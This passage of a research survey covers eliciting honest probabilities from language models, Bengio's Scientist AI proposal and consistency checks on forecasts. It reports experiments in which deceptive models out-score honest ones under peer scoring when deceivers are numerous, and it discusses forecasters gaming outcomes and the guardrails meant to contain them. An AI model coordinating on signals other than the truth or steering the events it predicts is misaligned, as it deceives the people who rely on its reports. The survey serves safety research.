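Giving blanket answers a score of zero doesn't stop reporters from coordinating on something easier to observe than the truth. Suppose engineers have to say whether each machine has fault C. Diagnosing it takes an hour, so they all answer "yes" when the serial number ends in 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each engineer then answers "yes" for 40% of machines, and any two or three engineers all answer "yes" for the same 40%. From these frequencies, the surrogate equations give error rates of zero, so the engineers appear to diagnose the fault perfectly.

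The honesty theorem doesn't cover this case, because the reports are no longer independent given the fault. Liu and colleagues state that no mechanism can elicit honest predictions without access to the truth if reporters can coordinate through such side information. A better formula therefore can't solve the problem, but the owner can hide the serial numbers, keep the engineers apart or open a few machines at random.

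For language models, the shared signal could be a style of writing. The answers in Qiu and colleagues' experiments were typically 300–1,000 words long, and most of the score came from the reasoning rather than the final answer. A source might therefore earn points by helping the expert predict another model's wording. The researchers also tested three honest and three deceptive models from different families, to check that similarity alone didn't explain their results, and found the same general pattern.

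They found a clearer weakness when there were more deceivers. Among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B with a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored better when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed across subjects when there were three deceivers.

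### Errors that every reporter shares

Reporters can make the same mistakes without colluding. Suppose many texts repeat a standard account that is wrong on 15% of a set of claims. Several language models have learned this account, and each departs from it independently on 5% of the claims. Their real error rate is 18.5%, but their reports agree exactly as often as those of reporters who are wrong only 5% of the time, because the standard account takes the place of the truth in the equations.

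Suppose the owner uses these models as references to score two others, one that always gives the standard account a probability of 0.95 and one that always gives the true account 0.95.

| Model | Average surrogate loss | Real Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the standard account | 0.0025 | 0.1375 |
| Knows the truth | 0.1375 | 0.0025 |

The scores are exactly reversed. If the better-informed model can predict the others' answers, it also scores higher by repeating the standard account than by reporting what it believes. The mechanism rewards the models that believe the account for reporting honestly, but their reports are false on 15% of the claims. A mechanism can thus elicit beliefs without providing any evidence that they are true.

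Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help, because it makes the estimate of the 5% more precise but doesn't change the 15%. Checking whether four models agree as often as the equations predict might reveal an error that only some of them share, but it wouldn't reveal this one, because the standard account fits the equations perfectly.

This is probably the most serious objection to using peer scores on language models, because developers train different model families on much of the same public text. It is less serious in mathematics, where a model can often detect a popular mistake by working through the problem, than for a disputed historical cause, where the text may be nearly all the evidence the model has. Qiu and colleagues' tests with different families don't settle the matter, because their deceptive models were told to depart from what they knew, whereas a shared misconception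 would appear in the honest answers too.

Reporters with different evidence would help more than additional models. One engineer might listen to the alarm while another measures vibration and a third reads the maintenance log. The owner could also include claims with known answers that public texts commonly get wrong, and measure how often the models repeat those mistakes. That would directly estimate the models' shared error on those claims, though the rate could be quite different for causes that nobody has been able to check.

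## The Scientist AI proposal for probabilities of unobserved statements

A language model trained to imitate public text will tend to repeat a mistake that appears in most of that text, and comparing the model with similar ones may not expose the mistake. Under the Scientist AI proposal, the training data would record who made each claim, and the model would have to judge separately whether the claim is true.

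The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio developed the idea in stages. In blog posts in 2024, he proposed cautious bounds on the risk of an action. Suppose that restarting the machine after an alarm starts a fire with probability 0.3 under fault C and 0.01 under the other two faults. The average risk, weighted by the engineer's posteriors, is 0.12, but a cautious bound uses the highest risk under any explanation that is still plausible, which is 0.3. As evidence rules out false explanations, the bound moves toward the risk under the true explanation.

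A February 2025 research plan described a fuller system, with one part that proposes theories to explain the data and another that weighs those theories to answer questions. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, that June with $40 million from philanthropists to build the system. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as a system that is highly intelligent but cannot hold or pursue goals of its own. The 2026 safety paper by Bengio and colleagues gives the most detailed version of the proposal.

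### Sorting text into observations and claims

The first step, contextualization, turns raw data into two kinds of records. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, and where and when. Anything that isn't clearly a factual observation counts as a communication act.

For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record would state only that the website made this claim in 2025. The record is true, so the model can learn from it without accepting the claim. Even "Hello!" becomes a true statement once the record names the person who said it.

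The distinction matters because a Bayesian model treats its data as certain. If the data contained the Flat Earth claim itself, the model would have to give it a probability of 1, and no later evidence could lower that.

Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting of statements must achieve but provide no program that does it, and the boundary between factual statements and hypotheses is still unclear. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, but scientists inferred this from many studies, so it looks more like a hypothesis under the paper's definition. Even a city's average temperature usually enters a dataset as a weather service's report. A strict rule would therefore classify few statements as factual observations, and a lenient one would make some errors impossible to correct.

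### From a contested claim to a probability

Whenever a record contains a claim, the design requires that the claim's truth be one of the latent variables that could explain the record. Other such variables might be the source's knowledge or motives.

Suppose the alarm sounds and a technician writes in the maintenance log that the machine has fault C. The manufacturer would have to pay to repair fault C, and its representative denies that the machine has it.

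| Raw data | Record after contextualization |
|---|---|
| Alarm signal, May 3 | Factual observation: the alarm sounded on May 3 |
| "It's fault C." | Communication act: the technician wrote in the maintenance log on May 3 that the machine has fault C |
| "This is not fault C." | Communication act: the manufacturer's representative wrote to the owner on May 4 that the machine does not have fault C |

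After the alarm alone, fault C has a probability of 0.390. How much the log entry adds depends on whether the technician inspected the machine, which has a prior probability of 0.3. If he did, he writes "C" with probability 0.9 when the fault is C and 0.05 when it isn't. If he didn't, he always writes "C" after an alarm. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Did the technician inspect the machine? | Probability after the alarm and log entry | Probability of fault C in that case |
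|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.141 | 0.920 |
| No | 0.859 | 0.390 |

Averaging the two cases gives fault C a probability of 0.46. The entry also lowers the probability that the technician did an inspection, because a technician who hadn't done one would certainly have written "C".

If the representative would always deny fault C when it is absent and would deny it with probability 0.9 when it is present, the denial multiplies the odds of the fault by 0.9. The probability falls only to 0.44, because the representative would probably have denied the fault even if it were present.

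Now suppose ten colleagues forwarded the technician's entry. A model that recognized these messages as copies would not change its answer. A model that mistook them for reports from ten more technicians, each of whom might have inspected the machine independently, would raise its probability from 0.46, its value after the log entries, to 0.95. The sources and dates in the records may help the model recognize copies, but it still has to work out who relied on whom.

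The likelihoods in this example are invented. A real system would have to learn them from other records, such as cases in which a mechanic later opened the machine.

### The Explainer and the Predictor

One component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that may bear on a question, such as "the technician inspected the machine". A second, the Predictor, written Q, gives each statement a probability.

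The Predictor can answer a question directly, in a single pass through the network, or by averaging several answers. To produce each of these answers, the Explainer proposes some latent statements, and the Predictor draws truth values for them from its own probabilities and answers the question as if those values were correct. In the example, the Predictor would assume an inspection in about 14% of the draws and give fault C a probability of 0.920. In the rest, it would give fault C a probability of 0.390. With 20 draws, the average would typically be off by about 0.04.

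Bengio and colleagues compare these latent statements to a sketch of a proof. A network may be unsure of a mathematical conjecture when it judges it directly, but more confident once it has a plausible outline of a proof. The user can read the proposed statements as well as the final probability.

The Explainer is also needed in training. Nobody recorded whether the technician inspected the machine, so training on observed statements alone would give the Predictor no feedback about the inspection. But an inspection makes some log entries more probable than others, so the records can be used to correct the Predictor's estimate indirectly. Training chains of reasoning with GFlowNets relies on the same principle. However, if the Explainer never proposes an important possibility, such as that ten messages are copies of one, averaging over its explanations will not account for that possibility.

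### The posterior as the only target

The probabilities are supposed to come from a posterior over causal models. Here, a causal model is a program that determines whether each statement is true, based on the statements that cause it and on chance. The prior gives every program a positive probability and is meant to favor short ones. Conditioning on the n records in the dataset gives the posterior, written Pₙ.

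The posterior also accounts for which statements are in the dataset. In principle, it can therefore correct for mechanics who open only certain machines, if it has learned how they choose them.

The training objective J must be zero when the Predictor matches this posterior on every question and positive otherwise:

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

This is a requirement, and Bengio and colleagues do not give a full formula that meets it. The trajectory balance loss does something similar for a GFlowNet, but it requires calculating the prior times the likelihood of each explanation, which nobody knows how to do for every statement that people can express in English.

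The paper also requires that at least one of the causal models be correct, which rules out misspecification in theory. It argues that programs and natural language together can express every known scientific theory. But a real network can consider only a tiny part of such a large class of models, so it may still miss the correct one.

### Epistemic caution

The most dangerous errors are confident answers that the evidence doesn't justify. Bengio and colleagues define a failure of epistemic caution at level ρ as either of two cases:

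- Q is above 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior is below 1 − ρ.
- Q is below ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ.

At level 0.1, the Predictor fails if its answer is above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1.

| Predictor's answer | Posterior | Failure at level 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | No, because the posterior is also above 0.9 |
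| 0.02 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | No, because the answer is not confident |

The last answer is the least accurate of the four, but it wouldn't lead anyone to treat the matter as settled.

A Predictor is epistemically cautious in the limit if the share of questions on which it fails shrinks to zero as training continues. Every failure at level 0.1 involves an error of more than 0.05, so if nearly all errors eventually become smaller than that, failures become rare. For example, an average error of 0.002 would allow failures on at most 4% of questions. This proof assumes the convergence, and nobody can measure the average error without knowing the posterior.

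Caution is also measured against the posterior, not the truth. If misleading evidence gives a false claim a posterior of 0.99, the Predictor can answer 0.99 and still count as cautious. The guarantee covers questions as they typically arise in use, so the Predictor could still be overconfident on rare ones.

Even so, the definition sets a definite standard for the probabilities of unobservable explanations. We may never know whether a minister meant to mislead, but the prior and the data determine whether the posterior probability that he did is below 0.3. If the Predictor answers 0.25 with an error of at most 0.02, the posterior probability is at most 0.27, which is below 0.3.

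### Training without rewards for consequences

A forecaster can sometimes improve its accuracy by influencing the event it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then plays badly on purpose.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove any reward for this. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset, and neither the objective nor their choice between versions of the network may depend on the effects its answers would have on the world. For instance, they couldn't keep one version because its answers had pleased customers. They may add later events to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

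The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. Suppose the owner runs the machine more gently when the announced probability q of an alarm is higher, so that the actual probability is 0.6 − 0.5q. The only forecast that remains correct after its release is 0.4. Other situations may have several such forecasts, and separate software then has to choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit. Questions about past causes are simpler, because announcing a probability for fault C can't change which fault set off yesterday's alarm.

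Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They consider ways of relabeling possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in future tosses of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabeled version the same way.

In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, with probabilities that depend partly on the released forecast. An invariant Predictor can't steer the number toward +5 from both sides, because any pull toward +5 must come with an equal, mirror-image pull toward −5. But it could steer the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has, which the paper does not analyze.

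### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Training could still produce a harmful Predictor by accident, so the design adds a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer. Unlike the cautious bounds of 2024, the harm estimate averages over explanations. The threshold for withholding an answer has to be low enough to allow for errors in the estimate.

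A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm above a set limit, as judged by the posterior. The paper's main theorem states that at every step of training

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by their loss. C is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous Predictors in a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

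The theorem follows from these definitions by simple algebra, so its practical value depends on whether C and R are both small. Nobody can currently calculate either. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training never rewards harmful consequences, and that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that could damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio likewise argued that agentic Predictors make up an exponentially small fraction of all possible ones.

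The errors are unlikely to be independent in a neural network, which applies what it has learned to many cases. If the network wrongly learned that a certain kind of manipulation is harmless, that one mistake could cause all 10,000 errors, and the probability of making them all would be closer to 0.01. The enormous exponent therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence, and the paper acknowledges that dangerous Predictors may be less rare if the errors line up with directions in which the loss hardly changes.

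The argument also requires the exact posterior to be safe behind the guardrail, and does not cover misuse, deliberately manipulated data or harm from ordinary mistakes.

### What the paper proves and what it assumes

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Epistemic caution improves with training until failures are negligible | Proved, if the Predictor converges to the posterior |
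| The Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all questions in use | Assumed |
| Facts about the world, and not just records of speech, play a central part in the best causal models | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| The Predictor interprets statements as people intend | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if C is finite |
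| C and R are small | Argued informally |

The assumption about meaning would fail if the network learned to use "the machine has fault C" to mean "the maintenance log blames fault C". It could then give the probability that the log blames the fault, rather than the probability that the machine has it. Bengio and colleagues expect paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements to make the network learn the correct meaning, because a wrong one would fit them badly. They suggest testing this with pairs of questions, one about whether a claim is true and one about whether a source made it. The network might also contain beliefs that never appear in its output, a problem they say the design only partly addresses.

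In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that making an AI system honest requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. That describes the plan accurately, but the paper leaves both changes to be worked out. The title of LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is stronger than the theorem, which puts an upper bound on the probability of one kind of danger under conditions that nobody has yet verified.

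### What LawZero had built by late 2026

No published experiment had tested a trained Scientist AI Predictor by late November 2026. At that time, LawZero's research page listed the 2025 plan, the non-technical overview and an experiment on existing language models, but it omitted the safety paper, so it may have omitted other work too. The listed experiment found that the models could identify which sentence researchers had targeted when disturbing the models' internal activity, which is a different ability from judging claims. Potash's tests of unobserved causes also used existing models.

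LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. In November, Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that would block harmful actions by other AI systems.

LawZero does not plan to build the Predictor from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate uncontextualized text. But Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning one on contextualized data as an experiment. This would take fewer resources than building the Predictor, and it could show whether the method improves accuracy before the theory is settled.

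### Whether compression favors the truth

The argument for the assumption about facts is based on compression. One fact can explain many separate statements, so a model that includes the fact describes the data more briefly.

Suppose 20 engineers examine a machine, and 18 report fault C while two deny it. If each report were an independent coin toss, recording them all would take 20 bits. If the reports instead depend on whether the machine has fault C, and each engineer is right 90% of the time, recording them takes about 10 bits, including one for whether the fault is present. The data therefore favor a shared cause. But that cause could also be a manual that blames fault C. If all 20 engineers read it and followed it 90% of the time, this explanation would save exactly as many bits, so other evidence is needed to tell whether the fault is real.

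Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a related idea by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

He measured the share of probability that a model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

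| Model size (parameters) | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Only the largest model assigned higher probability to the truth than to random errors, and no model assigned higher probability to the truth than to the coherent false rule. The smallest models scored low partly because they assigned some probability to solutions absent from the training data.

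A more common test, which compares the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, would have given a much better result. The largest model passed it 87.4% of the time with random errors. But a model can pass this test without favoring the truth. If errors can take ten equally likely forms, a model that reproduces the frequencies gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong form 5%, so it wins every comparison.

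Krestnikov then tested compression more directly by making the false rule longer. The rule added a number from a table to the first product, and the table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If models favored the system with the shorter description, the correct share should have risen with the size of the table. It did not rise in the 86-million-parameter models, where it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. Krestnikov has therefore withdrawn an earlier claim that compression explains the preference for truth. The 55.6% also shows that models can sometimes favor the truth over a single false rule, for reasons he has not identified.

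Predictability seemed to matter more. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was 54% to 57% when the errors were random. It fell to 43% to 45% when one digit in the problem determined which error appeared, a pattern the models could learn. The correct solution was still more probable than the error that the digit determined. The lower share may mean only that the models were less sure of the correct solution.

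These experiments do not test the Scientist AI design. The models were given only the conflicting solutions, without sources or dates, and had no variable for whether a solution was true. Given only this evidence, splitting the probability equally between two coherent systems is reasonable. A few confirmed calculator outputs, recorded as factual observations, would let a Bayesian model tell the two rules apart.

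The results still weaken the assumption where such observations are scarce. A popular myth or an official account of a government's fall can be as coherent as the truth, and the surviving records may be nearly all communication acts. Repetition makes this worse. When 80% of the solutions in Krestnikov's data followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. Contextualization would help only if the model could tell that many of the repetitions shared an origin.

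In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) objects more broadly to using probability as a guide to truth. Rare events happen every day, and a language model that saw "the capital of France is Berlin" often enough would be likely to say it. He argues that we should instead trust what stays the same across independent sources and changing conditions.

Much of this criticism applies to models that imitate text and not to the Scientist AI, which would treat the repeated sentence as evidence about its sources. Agreement among independent sources would also raise a claim's posterior probability in the Scientist AI, so the two approaches partly overlap. But invariance doesn't solve the problem of coherent falsehood, because a myth can also appear in every source. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that asking one model from several perspectives can't expose an error that runs through all its training data.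 He recommends other models, retrieved documents or experiments to find such errors.

### Causes that passive data cannot separate

The best prediction may not identify a cause. In an example from Lopez-Paz, a quantity Y equals its cause X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus separate noise. When all the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best linear prediction of Y gives X₁ and X₂ a weight of 0.5 each. Its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for a prediction from X₁ alone. But X₂ is an effect of Y, so changing X₂ directly would not change Y.

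A Bayesian comparison of causal models can avoid this mistake if the data come from varied conditions. When the noise in Y and the spread of X₁ both triple, the weights for predicting Y change to 0.1 and 0.9, but the rule that produces X₂ from Y stays the same. A causal model with the arrows in the right direction can use that same rule in every condition, whereas one with the arrows reversed needs a new rule for each. The correct model is therefore simpler and will tend to get a higher posterior probability.

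Without such variation, the data may never be enough to answer the question. Suppose the machine is hot half the time and vibrates half the time, and the two conditions are both present or both absent in 90% of observations. Either condition may cause the other.

| Causal model | Prior | Posterior after any number of observations | Probability of vibration if someone cools the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
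| Heat causes vibration | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Vibration causes heat | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Because both models predict the same observations, the average forecast for a cooled machine, 0.22, depends on the prior no matter how many observations are collected. This identifiability problem is serious for a system that learns from a fixed dataset and must also predict the effects of actions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of their causal models cannot be distinguished, such as one in which a mass in kilograms determines the mass in pounds and one in which the reverse is true. That ambiguity is harmless, but whether heat causes vibration or vibration causes heat determines which repair will work.

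One reply is that a fixed dataset can include experiments, such as cooling a machine and recording the result. Text also describes experiments and states causal conclusions. Lopez-Paz quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had proved that observational studies alone can't answer causal questions but reconsidered that proof after realizing that training text may contain causal information. In the Scientist AI, however, most of that information would arrive as communication acts, so its usefulness would be limited by how well the model judges the sources.

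Another reply is that the Predictor's target is the posterior, which should give weight to more than one causal model when the evidence doesn't settle which is right. This is consistent with the paper's condition that the dataset eventually provide all the information about causes that observable facts contain, since that information may not identify a single causal model. An answer of 0.22 would then accurately reflect the evidence, though the owner would also need to know that it is a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.5. The Explainer could show this by proposing the two causal directions as latent statements.

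People can also run the missing experiment and add its result to the dataset for the next training run. Consequence-invariance permits this because the result enters as an ordinary observation and does not reward an earlier Predictor for its effects. This option is available when an engineer can cool the machine, but not for the fall of a government, which nobody can rerun with one of the pressures removed.

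## Consistency checks that need no known answer

The forecast of 0.22 for a cooled machine was an average over two causal models, 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5. If a language model gave those four numbers and then put the probability that a cooled machine vibrates at 0.35, its answers would contradict each other. Anyone could detect the contradiction without cooling the machine or knowing whether heat causes vibration. Researchers have built several tests on this idea, and the tests apply even to questions that nobody will ever settle.

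### Direct answers and averages over explanations

The rule behind the example is the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z), summed over the explanations z

The left side is the direct answer, and the right side is the average over explanations.

Potash used this law to test seven language models in October 2026. The Scientist AI's Predictor is supposed to obey the law, but these models weren't trained to. Potash put each question in a separate conversation so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. For a pump with three possible faults, the seven questions covered the probability that the pump would fail within 30 days, the probability of each fault, and the probability of failure given each fault.

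In another problem, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Given the sources' track records, the probability that one newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if that newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the direct answer for the probability of closure should be 0.307.

Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the average in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of one half. The table shows the lowest and highest mean gap among the seven models for each kind of problem. Some versions stated every probability, while others used only words such as "usually".

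| What the model reads | Hidden variable | Mean gaps, numbers stated | Mean gaps, words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump inspection log | Which of three faults is present | 0.000–0.006 | 0.044–0.275 |
| Sources' reports on an event | Whether one source is careful | 0.000–0.055 | 0.078–0.382 |
| Table of battery counts | Production line | 0.000–0.047 | not tested |
| Reports on a claim with several parts | Truth of one part, or whether one source is careful | 0.012–0.376 | 0.164–0.798 |

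The claims in the last row came from a collection of real claims, with invented names so that the models couldn't answer from memory. These claims produced the largest gaps. The pump problems, which resemble the running example, were much easier.

A gap may be partly due to chance, because a model may answer differently when the wording changes. Potash therefore asked some questions in three wordings. If the gaps are +0.3, 0 and −0.3, the model is unstable, and averaging several answers would help. If they are +0.3 every time, its judgments conflict regardless of wording. To estimate the persistent part, Potash averaged the three gaps for each item and took the mean of the squared averages. From that mean, Potash subtracted a third of the variance due to wording, which is the amount that remains in an average of three, and then took the square root.

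| Model | Mean gap | Wording noise | Persistent part (95% interval) | Correlation of gap with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.49 |
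| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.40 |

Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap and similar wording noise, but when the wording changes, GLM's gaps scatter roughly around zero while Gemini's scatter around other values. Averaging over several wordings would therefore reduce both models' gaps but leave a clear inconsistency only in Gemini's answers. The persistent gaps differed in size and sign from item to item, so a fixed correction to a model's answers would not remove them. Longer reasoning didn't help either. DeepSeek used about 16,900 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol about 400. When one wording of a question drew more reasoning than another, the gap was no smaller on average.

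The last column matters most for explanations that nobody can check. Potash had the correct probabilities, and within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer. Errors were 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on items with gaps above 0.5 as on items with gaps of at most 0.1. Part of this is arithmetic, since two answers to the same question that differ by 0.5 can't both be within 0.2 of the truth.

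But a gap between the direct answer and the average over explanations doesn't show which is more accurate. When the gap was above 0.5, the average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. Over all items, the average was closer less than half the time for every model.

One battery problem shows how the check can expose a specific mistake. DeepSeek gave 0.6735 as the probability that a battery would keep its capacity if technicians charged it slowly. That was the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, so it did not account for the effect of the production line. DeepSeek's own answers about the two lines were all correct and implied the right figure, 0.605.

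The sample was small, with only 95 items answered by all seven models and 57 used to estimate the persistent part. Claude Opus 5.5's estimate is zero, but its interval reaches 0.14, so the test can't establish whether it or GPT-6.1 Sol is more coherent.

### Beliefs before and after the evidence

The same law restricts how beliefs may change. Before the trial, the engineer can work out what she will believe after either result.

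| Fault | Now | If the alarm sounds (probability 0.41) | If it stays silent (0.59) | Expected later belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.244 | 0.678 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.366 | 0.254 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.390 | 0.068 | 0.2 |

For fault A, the expected future probability is 0.41 × 0.244 + 0.59 × 0.678 = 0.5, the same as the engineer's current probability. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If she expected to be more confident in fault A tomorrow, she should already be more confident today. Her probability is more likely to rise than to fall, but the fall would be larger, so the average change is zero.

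*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this property into a test of reasoning. The score is the slope of a straight line fitted to predict the change in a model's belief from its initial belief. A positive slope means that models tend to move further toward the side they already favor, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 gains on average 0.08 relative to one that starts at 0.1. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to move away from the side initially favored.

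The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned alone or debated a copy of themselves, under three kinds of instruction. GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each step. (Its estimates correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people on small samples.)

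When models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 setups. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling models to think critically changed the overall average little. In debates about forecasts, no slope differed significantly from zero.

For forecasts, slopes further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. The same link could not be shown for paper decisions, perhaps because the committees' decisions are noisy. There is therefore some evidence that the test works as a warning sign, but that evidence is weakest where known answers are scarce.

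*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested for drift when a model sees only its own answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one text. Under the martingale property, the average probability of each option should stay the same along the sequence, but it shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the text with five answers that the model had given separately removed most of the shift.

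Models made the opposite error, changing their beliefs too much, when they received new data. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose successive batches of experiments, such as which protein variants to test. A judge model read 13,484 reasoning traces and estimated the probability that the tested model assigned to each ingredient or setting being part of the best candidate. The slopes were negative at every step, whether or not the prompt named the chemicals, and the first update was about three times as large as later ones. Igoe and colleagues' models also overreacted to experimental results.

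Akke and colleagues first had to correct a flaw in the score. If the judge's estimates contain random errors, a belief that it overestimates at one step will usually appear to fall at the next. A perfectly rational reasoner then gets a slope of

−(variance of the errors) / (variance of the true beliefs + variance of the errors)

For example, if true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the slope is about −0.06. The correction uses the belief from one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the current change. In a simulation with a rational agent, the slope was −0.035 before the correction and 0.002 after it. If GPT-4o's errors in He and colleagues' study were also independent from step to step, they lowered the measured slopes, so the real entrenchment was somewhat stronger than reported.

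Another problem remains whenever evidence comes from outside. The expected change in the engineer's belief is zero under her own probabilities, but a researcher averages over what really happens. Suppose faults A, B and C actually occur in 20%, 30% and 50% of machines, so the alarm sounds 59% of the time. If the engineer's priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, her belief in fault A will fall to 0.42 on average. Across the three faults, her slope is −0.46, even though she applies Bayes' rule correctly every time.

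A negative slope can therefore come from a bad prior as well as from overreaction. The rational agent in Akke and colleagues' simulation had the correct prior, so the simulation didn't test the effect of a bad one. Their models may have started with a bad prior about the chemistry and then updated it reasonably.

### Betting against a set of forecasts

An older method tests any number of related probabilities together by treating each one as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that the prices are coherent exactly when no combination of purchases and sales guarantees a profit. A combination that does guarantee a profit is called a Dutch book, which is a form of arbitrage.

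Suppose the engineer gives probabilities of 0.244 to fault A, 0.366 to fault B and 0.70 to "A or B". A trader buys tickets on A and B from her for a total of 0.61 and sells her a ticket on "A or B" for 0.70. If the fault is A or B, he collects 1 and pays out 1. If it is C, no ticket pays. Either way he keeps 0.09, or 0.03 per ticket, so we know he profits without opening the machine to find the fault. The 0.03 also measures her incoherence, because it is the smallest change to each price that makes them consistent if she spreads the correction evenly, to 0.274, 0.396 and 0.67.

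In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr evaluated AI models on tasks without known answers by looking for logical conflicts among the models' answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures such conflicts by the arbitrage they allow. It also introduces ArbitrageForecaster, a program that removes the arbitrage by adjusting a model's forecasts on related questions, such as a statement and its negation.

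Their tests check selected relations between forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead calculate the largest guaranteed profit from betting against an entire set of forecasts. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return. Four ranges of return combine into 14 events, and the models were asked about each event in a separate session. The test was repeated for 100 combinations of stock and date.

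The average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were similar (correlation 0.91). Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which would affect their accuracy scores.

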